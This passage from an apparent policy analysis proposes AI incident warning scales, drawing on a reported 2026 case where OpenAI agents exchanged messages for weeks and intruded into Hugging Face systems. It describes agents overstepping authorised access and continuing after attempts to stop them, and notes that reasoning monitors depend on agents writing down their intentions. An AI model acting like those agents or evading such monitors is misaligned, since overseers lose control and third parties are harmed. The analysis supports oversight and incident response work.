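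For the world as a whole in autumn 2026, a strict reading of IST's scale gives Level 2, because documented cases in ordinary use remain sporadic. A loose reading gives Level 5 because of a single incident. Level 3 is the most defensible rating, given the growing sophistication and coordination seen in July.

### Scales that lead to action

A warning level is useful only if someone acts differently when it changes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow from several older scales, which rate different things and vary in how closely they are tied to a response.

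| Scale | What it rates | What a rating leads to |
|---|---|---|
| IST's warning levels | The overall situation, though one case can raise it | IST leaves the measures to later publications |
| UK terrorism threat levels | The threat of an attack | Security staff adjust their protective measures |
| US Cyber Incident Severity Schema | A single incident | Officials can identify incidents that need a coordinated national response |
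| Apollo's grades | The harm a single event does | Apollo recommends different responses but does not specify them |
| The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) | Whether an event is an incident or only a hazard | An entry in a public monitor |
| OpenAI's rule for severe alerts | A single alert | Staff pause the activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes |

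The American schema covers one incident at a time, which avoids one of the main problems with IST's scale. Officials can ask whether a particular event needs a national response without first agreeing on the state of the world. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its labels, is cruder, but it can class an event as an incident before the cause is known. On 20 July, when the public did not yet know what had caused the Hugging Face intrusion, the monitor classed it as an incident because it had done harm, whether through "malfunction or misuse".

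OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after the intrusion. For the most severe alerts, the people on duty are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within half an hour that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff investigated, found something real and let the test continue because nothing seemed to require stopping it. Under the new rule, failing to prove the alert false would have been enough reason to pause, but only if someone had put the alert in the most severe class. An alert about unusual network activity might not have qualified.

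OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate is plausible but optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write down what they intend.

These measures partly address IST's worry about speed. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. Commercial AI models refused to help because the material looked like an attack, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe alerts shut an activity down automatically. A false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work before anyone could object, so the rate of false alarms matters even more than when people respond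 to the alerts.

### Clearer rules for setting a level

The problems with the Replit and Hugging Face cases suggest several changes to IST's scale:

- **Rate incidents and the overall situation separately.** One bad case should raise its own level without automatically raising the world's.
- **Write "all of" or "any of" before every list of conditions.**
- **Count each act once,** however many indicators it fits.
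- **Record the setting.** A test that stayed contained, a test that reached outside systems and ordinary use are different kinds of evidence.
- **Leave motives out of the level.** Investigators can add them later, with the evidence for each.
- **Attach an action and a deadline to every level,** and name the person who must act.

An incident scale built on these rules might look like the one below. A row applies if any of its conditions is met, and the highest row that applies sets the level.

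| Level | Condition | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent crossed an authorised constraint in a test, with no effect outside it | The testers record the event and look for repeats before the next run |
| 2 | An agent read or changed a live system without permission | Its owner withdraws the access it used, on the same day |
| 3 | The behaviour lasted more than 24 hours, returned after an attempt to stop it, or reached another organisation | All copies pause within an hour; affected organisations hear within a day; someone outside the team approves any restart |
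| 4 | Two attempts to stop the agent have failed and it is still acting | The owner disconnects the systems it runs on and calls in the national authorities |

The Replit accident would be Level 2 if the agent's unauthorised activity lasted less than a day. OpenAI's agents would have reached Level 3 by 27 June, because they had been exchanging messages for over six weeks and a team had seen them doing so a month earlier. OpenAI would then have had to pause them, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. This assumes that the late-May observation was recorded where the responders in June could read it, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

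It is easy to write a rule that catches an incident after reading the report on it, so a better test is how often the rule would have stopped harmless work. A developer could measure this by applying the rule to a year of old alerts and counting the pauses. If Level 3 came up every week, staff would soon learn to explain it away, and the 24-hour limit would need to be longer or apply only to certain kinds of access.

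The people running a test should not be the only ones to set its warning level, since they lose most from a pause. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an Oman Observer opinion article by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, proposes a council to consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of the current signals and what to do now if it is true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against that explanation, the gaps and the next steps. Patton's committee of intelligence officers did similar work on Soviet war preparations. Starting from the most dangerous explanation could push every warning level upwards, so the written case against it would be as important as the case for it.

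Such a body would need more than a company's summary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators must be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. METR did not have all of this access at OpenAI, where it could not run the main model. A provisional level can be set on less evidence, as long as it has a date by which someone will confirm or change it.

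To describe the overall situation, the council could publish the number of separate causes behind incidents at Level 2 or above, relative to the amount of agent work, and count leaked tests separately from ordinary use. It should also be able to report the level as "unknown". If only two developers report their incidents, a low figure describes only those two, and "unknown" would be more informative to a minister than "Level 1".
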